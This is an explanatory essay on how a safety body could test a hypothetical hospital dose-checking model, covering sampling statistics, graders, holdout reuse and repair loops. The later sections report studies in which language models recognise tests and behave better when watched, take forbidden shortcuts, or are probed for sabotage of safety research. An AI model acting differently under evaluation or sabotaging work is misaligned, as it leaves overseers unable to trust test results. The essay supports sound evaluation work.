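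A targeted search for failures doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, whether or not it finds any. Suppose the safety body spends a week looking for breaches of the dose rule among patients of extreme age and weight, and finds none. The search didn't cover ordinary pairs, so the model could still break the rule on one in fifty of them. If instead 40 of 1,000 hand-picked pairs break the rule, the 4% rate applies only to pairs chosen because they looked suspicious, and the rate on the wards could be far lower.

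The safety body could test its search by having the company plant 20 faults in a copy of the model without revealing where they are. If the search finds 18 of them, a clean result on the real model is some evidence that it has few faults, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

### How many orders a pass needs

The simplest sampling test allows no failures. A model that misses a fraction p of dangerous orders handles any one of them correctly with probability 1 − p. If the orders are independent of each other, it handles n in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The safety body wants a model right at the 2% limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

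0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The test therefore needs 149 dangerous orders and no misses. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula, n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − limit), and applies it to software that estimates shoppers' ages. For small limits at 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by the limit, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

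The 95% confidence means that a model that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a particular model that passed meets the limit, which also depends on what share of the models tested break it.

The zero-failure test often rejects models that meet the limit. A model with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.99^149, or about 22%. Even a model that misses one order in 1,000 fails about one time in seven.

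A good model is more likely to pass if the test uses a larger sample and permits some misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests planning for a true failure rate of about half the limit, which is 1% here. In each row below, the number of permitted misses is the highest that keeps a model with a true failure rate of 2% from having a 5% or greater chance of passing.

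| Orders tested | Misses permitted | Chance that a 2% model passes | Chance that a 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 2.8% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4.2% | 98% |

The permitted number of misses is well below 2% of the sample. In an earlier example the model missed 17 of 1,000 orders, or 1.7%. That is below the 2% limit but is weak evidence that the model meets it, because a model with a true miss rate of 2% would miss 17 or fewer about 29% of the time.

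The safety body could use three verdicts instead of two. With 1,000 orders, 12 or fewer misses would show that the model meets the limit. 29 or more would show that it doesn't, because a model exactly at the limit would do that badly only about 3% of the time. A count from 13 to 28 would leave the question open, and the safety body would record that gap in the evidence as a finding. Testing more orders could settle the question, but the safety body has to plan the extension in advance. If it keeps adding orders until the model passes, a bad model will get through more than 5% of the time.

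The limit also applies to each group of patients separately. A hundred dialysis orders are too few to show that the model meets it, since a model with a 2% miss rate would get all 100 right about 13% of the time. A good model can also fail the test for any one group. With 1,000 orders each for adults, children and dialysis patients, a model with a 1% miss rate in every group passes all three tests only about half the time.

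All these numbers assume independent cases. If the 149 orders come from 30 patients, with about five orders each, one misread kidney result could cause five misses, and the evidence is closer to 30 cases than 149. Engineers who test the laser scanners on self-driving cars have the same problem, because consecutive frames look much alike. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore counts either frames or whole recorded sequences as units, depending on which the test can treat as independent, and describes the zero-failure number as a minimum.

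One odd case can also have a large effect. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues simulated age checks in which a shop's software must catch every customer under 18, so they set the threshold just above the highest age the software guessed for a minor. One outlier among 600 simulated minors pushed the threshold up to 26.9 years, while a different set of 1,500 gave 25.1. They still prefer zero-failure tests when testing is cheap, because permitting a few failures can hide whether the software or the test case was at fault. For the dose checker, a pharmacist would need to re-read every missed order to confirm that it was dangerous, under a rule fixed in advance, or the company will dispute only the misses. The safety body should also fix the alarm threshold before the test, because choosing it afterwards, as in the age example, can make a system look more reliable than it is.

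### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure happens once in a million orders, the same formula gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999999, or about 3 million random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At one query a second, that takes 35 days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use handle billions a day. A hospital might never see such a failure, but a chatbot handling a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 of them daily.

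*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the failure rate is far below 1/n, a plain sample of size n nearly always contains no failures. Plain sampling therefore gives almost no information about whether the rate is one in 10 billion or much smaller.

Researchers have several ways to estimate how often a rare failure happens, and each needs an extra assumption. One method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance, and a few hundred samples give a rough estimate for each step. The method works only if some score measures how close an answer is to failing.

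*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. The method identifies these answers from the model's internal activity, so an evaluator who can only query the model can't use it.

Forecasting needs less access. The evaluator estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on each of 1,000 queries if asked repeatedly. The evaluator then measures how quickly that probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, and extends the trend to the worst query in 100,000. The forecasts assume that the trend continues, and they can change with the choice of test queries.

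Proving a program correct on most inputs can also reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the total failure rate in this case as the share of inputs the proof doesn't cover multiplied by the failure rate among them. If a proof covered all but one in 1,000 orders, the safety body would only have to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 on the rest to reach one in a million overall. That takes about 3,000 tests without a failure on the remaining orders, instead of 3 million on all of them.

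### Searching for a breach of the dose rule

To test the dose rule, the safety body generates pairs of orders that are identical except for the dose and subtracts the lower dose's score from the higher dose's. A negative gap breaks the rule. Most random pairs will have gaps well above zero, perhaps +0.20, and the search drops these pairs and concentrates on those with gaps closest to zero.

Suppose one pair, for a 70-year-old on 10 mg or 20 mg of morphine, has a gap of +0.03. The evaluator changes one detail of the patient at a time. Raising the age to 85 shrinks the gap to +0.01, so the evaluator keeps that change. Adding moderate kidney disease takes the gap to −0.04, which makes the pair a counterexample. The evaluator discards changes that widen the gap for that pair, and should repeat the search from other pairs in case it has got stuck. Pharmacists also need to rule out impossible patients,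 such as a two-year-old weighing 90 kg, or the company will reasonably ignore the result.

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, automated a more elaborate search that needs only queries:

1. Query the model with random inputs and record its answers.
2. Train a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests on the input, to imitate the model.
3. Have a solver calculate pairs for which the tree breaks the rule.
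4. Try those pairs, and variations on them, on the real model.
5. If none breaks the rule, add the model's real answers to the records, retrain the tree and return to step 3.

The directed search found violations in 68 of 90 small models, which were made by training nine kinds of learning algorithm on ten datasets. A method that spreads random pairs evenly over the possible inputs found violations in 58, and a standard random-testing tool found them in 42. One of the nine algorithms is supposed to produce only models that satisfy the rule, but the directed search found violations in two of its ten models. The other two methods found none in those ten.

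The directed search also missed nine models that at least one of the simpler methods caught. These models fitted their own training data badly, and the tree imitated them poorly. The real model can break the rule even when the tree obeys it, so an evaluator who has time for only one method should still spend part of that time testing random pairs.

### When a verdict needs judgement

The safety body can compare two scores by subtraction, but somebody has to judge whether the advice in the dose checker's note to the nurse is safe. Several pharmacists should grade the same notes without seeing each other's marks, so that the safety body can measure how much they agree.

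Raw agreement flatters graders when most notes are fine. Say two pharmacists grade 100 notes. Both call 85 safe and 5 unsafe, and they split on the other 10, with each of them the stricter one on 5. They agree on 90%. But each calls 90% of the notes safe, so two people handing out marks at random in those proportions would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes this:

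κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pharmacists' kappa of 0.44 is mediocre, so the safety body should make the criterion more precise before it attributes the problem to the model.

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers. The evidence that automated grading works is good when the criteria are narrow. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, an automated grader agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items, though all the answers came from one model. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of automated graders matched expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, but that human panel rescored only 30 cases.

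*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM graders' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, the grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a developer could truthfully advertise the higher figure.

Automated graders seem weakest at judging safety. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice in Indonesian, three experts rescored 50 answers and did not agree well with one another on clinical safety. Both automated graders gave clearly higher safety scores than the experts' consensus. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which also rechecked 50 items, all four automated graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. Adding graders doesn't help much if they all share the same bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites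 a comparison in which the best of five automated graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the graders improved agreement only a little. It recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

An automated grader can agree with the pharmacists on nearly every note and still miss most of the unsafe ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 notes are unsafe, and the grader correctly passes all the safe notes but flags only 12 of the unsafe ones. It agrees with the pharmacists on 98.2% of notes, but it reports a failure rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 3%. The reported rate is just low enough to pass the 1,000-case test. The safety body could catch this error if pharmacists re-read every flagged note and a random 200 of the cleared ones, which would contain about three or four of the 18 unsafe notes that the grader missed.

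Re-reading the flagged notes also matters, because graders can be too strict. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. People reviewed some of the cases that an automated grader had flagged as possible sabotage, and every case they reviewed was a false alarm.

### Cases unlike those in use

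A model can pass a well-run test and still fail in clinical use because the test cases were too clean. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) built an AI agent that asks where a model will be used and then alters test images to match. They used it to test a leading model for spotting melanoma, a skin cancer, and told the agent that the model would be used in rural clinics with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness cut the share of melanomas the model caught from 59% to 47%.

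The researchers then tested real images from other hospitals, and AUROC fell by more than 15%. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop supported the agent's warning, but the agent wrote in its summary that the model would miss one in three melanomas, when a model that catches 47% misses more than half. Evaluators who use such tools should check the arithmetic before a hospital acts on it.

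The safety body protects itself best by drawing orders at random from a full year of the hospital's own records, including nights and weekends. Existing test sets often have a different mix of patients from the hospital's. If children make up half of an old set but a tenth of the hospital's orders, miss rates of 1% for adults and 5% for children average 3% in the set and 1.4% in the hospital. Reweighting the results to match the hospital's mix corrects the average, though the children's rate still exceeds the limit for their group. Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of patients missing from the set.

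### Test material in the training data

Developers can accidentally train a model on test cases because they collect training text from the internet, where tests are published. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report accompanying the model) discloses that the training data included public items from one test, and that the reported scores came from a semi-private set that was not in that data. When Anthropic found leaked answers while testing Claude Opus 4.6, it removed them and reran the affected problems.

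The safety body's main safeguard is its withheld test set. The body should also ask which hospitals' records the company trained on, because an order from one of those hospitals isn't new to the model. If the body suspects a leak, pharmacists can write new orders of similar difficulty. A model that misses 0.5% of the old orders and 3% of the new ones has probably seen the old ones.

### Models that recognise a test

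Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognising tests to nearly matching American models within months.

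How often a model mentions a test unprompted varies much more. In the AI Security Institute's study, one model said it might be in a test in 13% to 17% of cases, and another did so in 27% to 36%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests. These figures are lower bounds on how often models notice a test, because a model can notice one without mentioning it.

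Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

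The models' success depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose sharply raised their success rate, and telling them a wrong one sharply lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and OpenAI was studying its own models.

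Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but any evaluator could easily repeat it.

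Evaluators should sometimes withhold a verdict. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of Apollo's early tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model said it was in a test so often that Apollo didn't think the results showed much either way. Anthropic could investigate further because it had access to the model's internals. When it suppressed an internal signal associated with being tested, misbehaviour rose moderately, so the ordinary test results had been somewhat too favourable.

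More realistic tests help with part of the problem. Souly and colleagues closely imitated a real coding tool. When they gave models everyday tasks in the imitation, the models could hardly tell it from real use, and the best guessed right only 62% of the time. The models still found the sabotage scenarios suspicious because the tasks themselves were unusual. That matters less if real users will ask for the same things, since a model would then be just as suspicious in use. An evaluator has no such reassurance about tasks that nobody yet gives to models.

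Evaluators should compare test results with records of real use. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, in which AI agents look for failures (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Monitoring catches only failures that occur during use, so it can't replace tests of rare and dangerous situations.

The invented dose checker's scores could depend on signs that an order is a test, even though the model doesn't reason about tests. If every made-up patient weighs exactly 70 kg and has no earlier prescriptions, the model may score their orders differently from those of real patients. To reduce this risk, the safety body can copy real records, change only what the test needs, and mix the test orders into ordinary traffic.

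### A tested version that differs from the released one

A pass applies only to the version the evaluator tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies companies that sell access to one language model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. Such a company may swap models for only some requests, or send suspected test questions to the advertised model and all other requests to the substitute.

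Suppose a dose checker runs on the company's servers. The tested model misses 1% of dangerous orders and a cheaper one misses 10%. If the company uses the cheaper one for a fifth of orders, the hospital's miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, which exceeds the limit. The safety body would not detect this if the company recognised its account and used only the tested model for it.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect partial swaps from the returned text, provided the auditor has its own copy of the advertised model. Swaps are hardest to detect when they affect only a small share of responses. An honest company may also run the advertised model on different hardware or with different settings, which changes the text slightly. The auditor has to allow for these differences without missing a real swap.

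The software around a model can matter as much as its weights. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested different models with the same supporting software. The software raised one model to the top of the scale on one measure and left another model unchanged. The paper recommends that every result name the model, the surrounding software and the configuration. The dose checker's configuration includes its alarm threshold, so a hospital that raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 to get fewer alarms is no longer using the system that passed, even though the weights are identical.

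If the company installs the dose checker on the hospital's computers, the safety body can send 50 of its test orders through the live system, from accounts that the company can't identify, and compare the scores with those from the test. The model should give the same order the same score every time, so a single difference is enough to stop and ask what changed. The safety body should repeat this check after every update.

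## Reporting failures and retesting the corrected system

When the hypothetical dose checker fails a test, the safety body has to decide how much to tell the company. A detailed report helps the engineers find the cause, but it also lets them fix only the cases it lists.

Suppose the model misses 3 of 149 dangerous orders and the safety body sends the company all three. The company writes a special rule for each one, and the model then passes the same test. On the wards it still misses about 2% of dangerous orders, because the three in the report were only a sample of those it misses.

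### Four kinds of report

| Report | Example | What the company can do with it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counterexample | "Same patient, morphine: 10 mg scores 0.62 and 20 mg scores 0.55" | Reproduce the failure and trace its cause | Breaches of "never" rules, and urgent dangers |
| Failure class | "The score falls as opioid doses rise in patients over 80" | Find its own examples and correct the pattern | Diagnosis, once the pattern is clear |
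| Score | "31 misses in 1,000" | Compare versions and see how far it has to go | Tracking progress during development |
| Pass or fail | "Fail" | Decide whether to try again | The verdict |

Evaluators should give the company a full counterexample when a single case breaks the rule, because the company can't dispute a failure that it can reproduce. They should also do so when patients are already in danger and speed matters more than keeping the case secret. However, once the company has seen a case, a correct answer on it is very little evidence of how the system will handle other cases.

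If the safety body describes only the class, it can still test the correction with other cases from that class. But the description may be wrong. For example, the model may fail on patients over 80 because they take many drugs. A company told only "patients over 80" may correct for age and leave a 50-year-old on nine drugs at risk. Including one or two full examples in the report makes this mistake less likely.

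Scores are useful while the company is comparing versions of its model, as long as they come from cases that won't decide the verdict. A pass-or-fail result reveals the least about the test cases, so it suits the verdict itself, but it gives the company little help in repairing the model. The safety body therefore needs separate sets of cases, one from which it shares full counterexamples and another for which it reports only pass or fail.

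### Repairing a model one counterexample at a time

Counterexample-guided repair is a formal version of finding a failure, fixing it and looking again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the problem roughly like this:

minimise J(θ), subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every permitted input x

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and J measures how badly the model does its ordinary job. The function f is negative when the model breaks the requirement on input x. For the dose rule, x is a pair of orders and f is the higher dose's score minus the lower dose's. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so the developer can't impose all the conditions directly. Instead, the loop builds up a list:

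1. A verifier, a program that can search all permitted inputs and prove when no violation exists, finds the worst violation. In the invented case this might be a morphine pair with a fall of 0.07.
2. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model handles every pair on the list correctly, at the least cost to its ordinary performance.
3. The verifier searches the adjusted model. If it finds another violation, perhaps a fentanyl pair with a fall of 0.05, that pair joins the list and the developer adjusts the weights again.
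4. If the worst value of f is zero or more, the model meets the requirement on every permitted input and the loop ends.

Boetius and colleagues show that whenever the loop ends, the repaired model is a solution to the full problem. It loses no more ordinary performance than necessary, at least compared with models that have nearby weights. Whether the loop will end is harder to determine.

They proved that it does for some simple models, including linear regression and single artificial neurons, when the requirement is also simple enough. Suppose that a tenfold gentamicin overdose must score at least 0.70 for every patient aged 18 to 100 who weighs 40 to 150 kg. A linear model only adds up weighted facts, so its lowest score always occurs at one of four combinations of extreme age and weight, such as an 18-year-old who weighs 150 kg. After at most four counterexamples, the verifier can find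 no more.

With a neural network, the worst patient might be 63 and weigh 71 kg, and the next correction could move the problem somewhere else. The researchers constructed a network for which the loop can run forever when inputs are unbounded. They left open whether the loop always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, which is the case that matters for the dose checker because doses, ages and weights all have limits.

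The loop can also run forever if the verifier returns any violation it finds instead of the worst one. In the paper's example, a model outputs θ − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, so θ must be at least 1. The developer starts with θ at zero and raises it only as far as the reported cases require. If the verifier reports the worst case, x = 1, one correction is enough. If it instead reports 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, rising but never reaching 1/2, the developer fixes each reported case but θ never reaches 1.

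In experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits or help aircraft avoid collisions, this danger did not show up. Repair usually took less computing time when the verifier stopped at the first violation, because finding the worst one is slow. Repair more often took fewer rounds when the verifier reported the worst violation. An outside evaluator should probably care more about rounds than computing time, since each round may require weeks of retraining and a new set of orders for pharmacists to judge.

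A loop that keeps going may also mean that this kind of model cannot meet the requirement. For linear regression, Boetius and colleagues skipped the loop and imposed the conditions for all the extremes at once. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models then met the requirement, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier repair methods. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so no adjustment of the weights could have repaired the remaining 28%. If the dose checker were also impossible to repair, more counterexamples would not help, and the company would need a different design.

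### When the evaluator can search but not prove

With black-box access, the safety body has only a falsifier for the dose rule, a search that can find violations but can't prove that none remain. The loop stops when the search finds no counterexamples, but the model may still violate the rule.

In the same experiments, the researchers tested the digit-recognition network with a falsifier first and used a verifier only after the falsifier found nothing more. The falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. But the verifier often found enough further violations to require several more repairs, so an evaluator with only a falsifier would have stopped too early. This falsifier also used the network's weights to guide its search, so an evaluator who could only query the network would probably do worse.

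The safety body should therefore decide before each round how hard it will search. It might allow 100,000 queries, half on the directed search from the last section and half on random pairs. It should start the directed search from new patients each time, because reusing the old ones would mostly revisit what the company has just repaired. If it finds nothing, it should record "no breach in 100,000 queries" and describe the method. For a stronger result, the company can add the code described earlier that stops the score from falling.

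### Why five tries make a pass weaker

The miss limit has a different problem, because a model can pass a sampling test by luck. A model exactly at the 2% limit has a 4.9% chance of passing the 149-order test. Suppose it fails, the company retrains it without changing the true miss rate, and the safety body draws 149 new orders. If this happens up to five times, the chance of at least one pass is:

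1 − (1 − 0.049)^5 ≈ 0.22

The company has done nothing wrong, but over five tests the risk of passing a model at the limit has risen from 5% to 22%. A hospital that hears only about the fifth test can't know this, so the safety body should publish the number of attempts.

The safety body can bring the overall chance of a wrong pass back to at most 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the five tries. Each test then allows a 1% chance of a wrong pass, which requires 228 orders without a miss (ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.98, rounded up). Five fresh tests need 1,140 orders in total.

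Good models are also more likely to fail stricter tests. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 22% chance of passing the 149-order test but only a 10% chance of passing the 228-order test. With 1,000 orders per test, the permitted number of misses would drop from 12 to 9, and the same model's chance of passing any one test would drop from 79% to 46%.

An equal split also requires everyone to agree on the number of tries beforehand. If nobody knows how many the company will need, the safety body can assign half of the remaining risk to each try, so the first gets 2.5%, the second gets 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%. The first three zero-miss tests then need 183, 217 and 252 orders, and each further try adds about 34.

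### What the company learns from the same cases

Pharmacists' time is expensive, so the safety body will be tempted to reuse its orders. If it does, the calculation above no longer holds, because the company can shape each new version around the previous result even without seeing the orders.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated the problem with an attack on machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden answers. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer for each case. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list scores well even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

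A simulation used 12,000 random answers, 4,000 of them for scoring. The final list was still right only about half the time on the other 8,000. With ordinary scoring, the false improvement grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions about double it.

Honest work can produce the same result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who uses a holdout set, the usual machine learning term for a withheld set. It contained 10,000 cases, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label, so no method could truly be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst chose measurements that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them, which many engineers would regard as careful practice. The combined predictor appeared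 to be right more than 63% of the time when the analyst tested it on the same holdout set.

The damage from reusing test data depends on how much the earlier answers reveal. Dwork and colleagues show that if those answers had N possible outcomes, the risk of a misleading result on the next test is at most N times what it would be on new data. An exact score on 1,000 orders has 1,001 possible values, so the limit for a 5% risk is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. However, a company would have to be extremely good at exploiting the score to raise the risk as far as the limit allows.

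### Reusing a withheld set with only pass or fail

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes giving only a pass or fail and stopping after one or a few passes. If the safety body stops at the first pass, the company gets another try only after hearing "fail". It could therefore have planned all its versions in advance by assuming that each answer would be "fail", so the withheld orders don't influence which versions it builds before the first pass.

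The safety body can keep the total risk to 5% by using the same 228 orders for all five tries, instead of 1,140 orders. For 100 tries it would need only 377, because the number of orders grows with the logarithm of the number of tries.

The method works only if no other information leaks. A pharmacist who tells an engineer "you were very close" has revealed part of the score. The orders must stay secret too, which is easiest with the sealed copy of the model described earlier. The test set must also still resemble the orders clinicians write. If the hospital opens a children's ward, an old set of adult orders can't show how the model performs there, even if it has stayed secret.

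Once the model is in use, by contrast, most routine updates should pass, so a "fail" is the informative result. The safety body can reuse the test set while every update passes and replace it after the first failure. The set would need 272 orders to cover twelve monthly updates at a total risk of 5%. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a similar approach for scientific journals, which could withhold part of a public dataset and check each new paper against it.

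### The reusable holdout

A company may need more than pass or fail during development. Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout to return numbers while revealing little about the withheld cases. Their main version, Thresholdout, would work like this for the dose checker:

1. The safety body gives the company one set of orders and withholds another.
2. For each new version, it compares the miss rates on the two sets.
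3. If the rates are close, it returns the rate on the disclosed set. The company already knows this number, so it learns only that the result roughly holds up.
4. If the rates are far apart, it returns the rate on the withheld set with some random noise added, and takes one unit off a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The cutoff for "close" also includes some noise, so the company can't work out its exact value. Suppose the cutoff is about 1 percentage point. If a version misses 1.0% of disclosed orders and 1.4% of withheld ones, the safety body returns 1.0%. If another version, trained too closely on the disclosed orders, misses 0.2% of those and 2.6% of the withheld ones, the safety body might return 2.8% and reduce the budget from five to four.

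If the withheld set is large enough, then with high probability every answer given before the budget runs out will be within a chosen distance of the true rate. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the set. The budget, which limits how many times the company can overfit to the disclosed cases, can grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size.

These guarantees are useful for very large datasets but offer the safety body almost no help. Suppose the body wants five answers within 1 percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of five. By the theorem, about 460 million dangerous orders would be enough, but the hospital in the earlier example has only 600 a year. Smaller sets can work in practice. With 10,000 withheld cases, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in the random-label experiment, and it could still find real patterns in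 a related experiment. But its answers there could be off by up to 4 percentage points, which is twice the miss limit.

Thresholdout also shouldn't be used to decide whether a version passes. If a version misses 1.8% of disclosed orders and 2.3% of withheld ones, Thresholdout could return 1.8%, which is below the limit, even though the withheld orders are better evidence and put the miss rate above it.

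### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, protects only one number, the best score so far. The safety body shows a new result only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of half a percentage point, the dose checker's results might look like this:

| Version | Miss rate on the withheld set | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.5% |
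| 2 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 2.5% |

The safety body rounds each new result to the nearest half point, so the company can't exploit small chance differences. Version 2, for example, is slightly better than version 1, but the rounding hides the difference. The drawback is that although version 4 is much worse than version 3, the company learns only that version 4 is not a clear improvement.

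In theory, the Ladder's largest error grows very slowly with the number of submissions and shrinks with the cube root of the number of test cases. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method's error can shrink faster than with the square root. Because the cube root reduces error so slowly, their theorem for the Ladder requires about 34 million orders to keep the displayed best rate within 1 percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence, given a half-point step and five versions.

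They also built a practical version of the Ladder that chooses the step from the data. It resisted the random-guessing attack with 4,000 scored answers. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest run by Kaggle, a competition-hosting company, it produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own method, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest. It is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because Kaggle's entrants had barely overfitted.

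The Ladder assumes that each developer has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The paper is about competitions, but a company could likewise gain extra accounts by submitting versions through three subsidiaries. The safety body should count the subsidiaries as one developer.

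### Four sets of cases

For a few rounds with a few hundred orders, the safety body is better off with a simpler design:

| Set | Who sees it | What it is for | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed cases | Both sides | Finding the cause of a failure | Grows every round |
| Withheld set | Safety body only | The verdict, as pass or fail | Replaced when the planned tries run out or a case leaks |
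| Fresh cases | Safety body only, until the retest ends | Checking whether this particular correction works beyond the reported cases | New every round |
| Regression suite | Both sides | Checking that old failures stay fixed and old successes survive | Grows with every correction |

The safety body chooses the withheld set before it knows what the company will change, which keeps the verdict fair. It writes the fresh cases afterwards to test the correction. If the company has repaired the score for 20 mg of morphine, the fresh cases should include doses of 15 mg and 25 mg, as well as other opioids. Because these cases target the correction, their failure rate doesn't estimate the rate on the wards.

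The safety body can also withhold some of the counterexamples it finds. Suppose the search turns up 40 pairs that break the dose rule, and the safety body sends 20 to the company and withholds the other 20. If the corrected model handles all 20 disclosed pairs and 18 of the withheld ones, the correction has fixed most of the underlying problem. If it handles all 20 disclosed pairs but only 3 of the withheld ones, the company has patched the examples it was given without fixing most of the underlying problem. The model still breaks the rule in both cases, but they call for quite different reports to the company. Near-identical pairs need to go into the same half, or the company could fix a withheld pair by fixing a disclosed one that closely resembles it.

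The regression suite contains every counterexample from earlier rounds, plus a broad selection of orders that earlier versions of the model got right. The company should have a copy so that it can run the suite before each submission. Because the company may have trained on these cases, a pass shows only that those faults have not returned.

To find new faults, the safety body should run the old and new versions on the same withheld orders and compare the results order by order. Suppose each version misses 10 of 1,000. The new version may still catch 8 orders that the old one missed and miss 8 that the old one caught. If 6 of the 8 newly missed orders are antibiotics for children, the correction has probably caused a regression that the overall rate doesn't show. The safety body can investigate this privately and write similar orders for the company instead of revealing the withheld ones.

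### ModelAuditor and the retraining of clinical models

An evaluator can also recommend how to correct the system. ModelAuditor, the AI agent that Kuhn and Buettner used on the melanoma model, does this for models that read medical images. Two sub-agents debate which measures to use and which of 22 kinds of image change to simulate. The agent then runs the tests, by default on a tenth of the supplied data, and explains the failures. It also recommends changes to the training images, such as varying the colour of tissue stains. An audit took 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and cost less than 50 cents.

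The researchers followed its advice when they retrained four kinds of model for each of three tasks. They compared the retrained models with the originals and with models trained using AutoAugment, a standard recipe that alters training images the same way for every task. The results below are for two of the four kinds, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, tested on images from hospitals or clinics that did not supply the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the accuracy on diseased samples and the accuracy on healthy ones.

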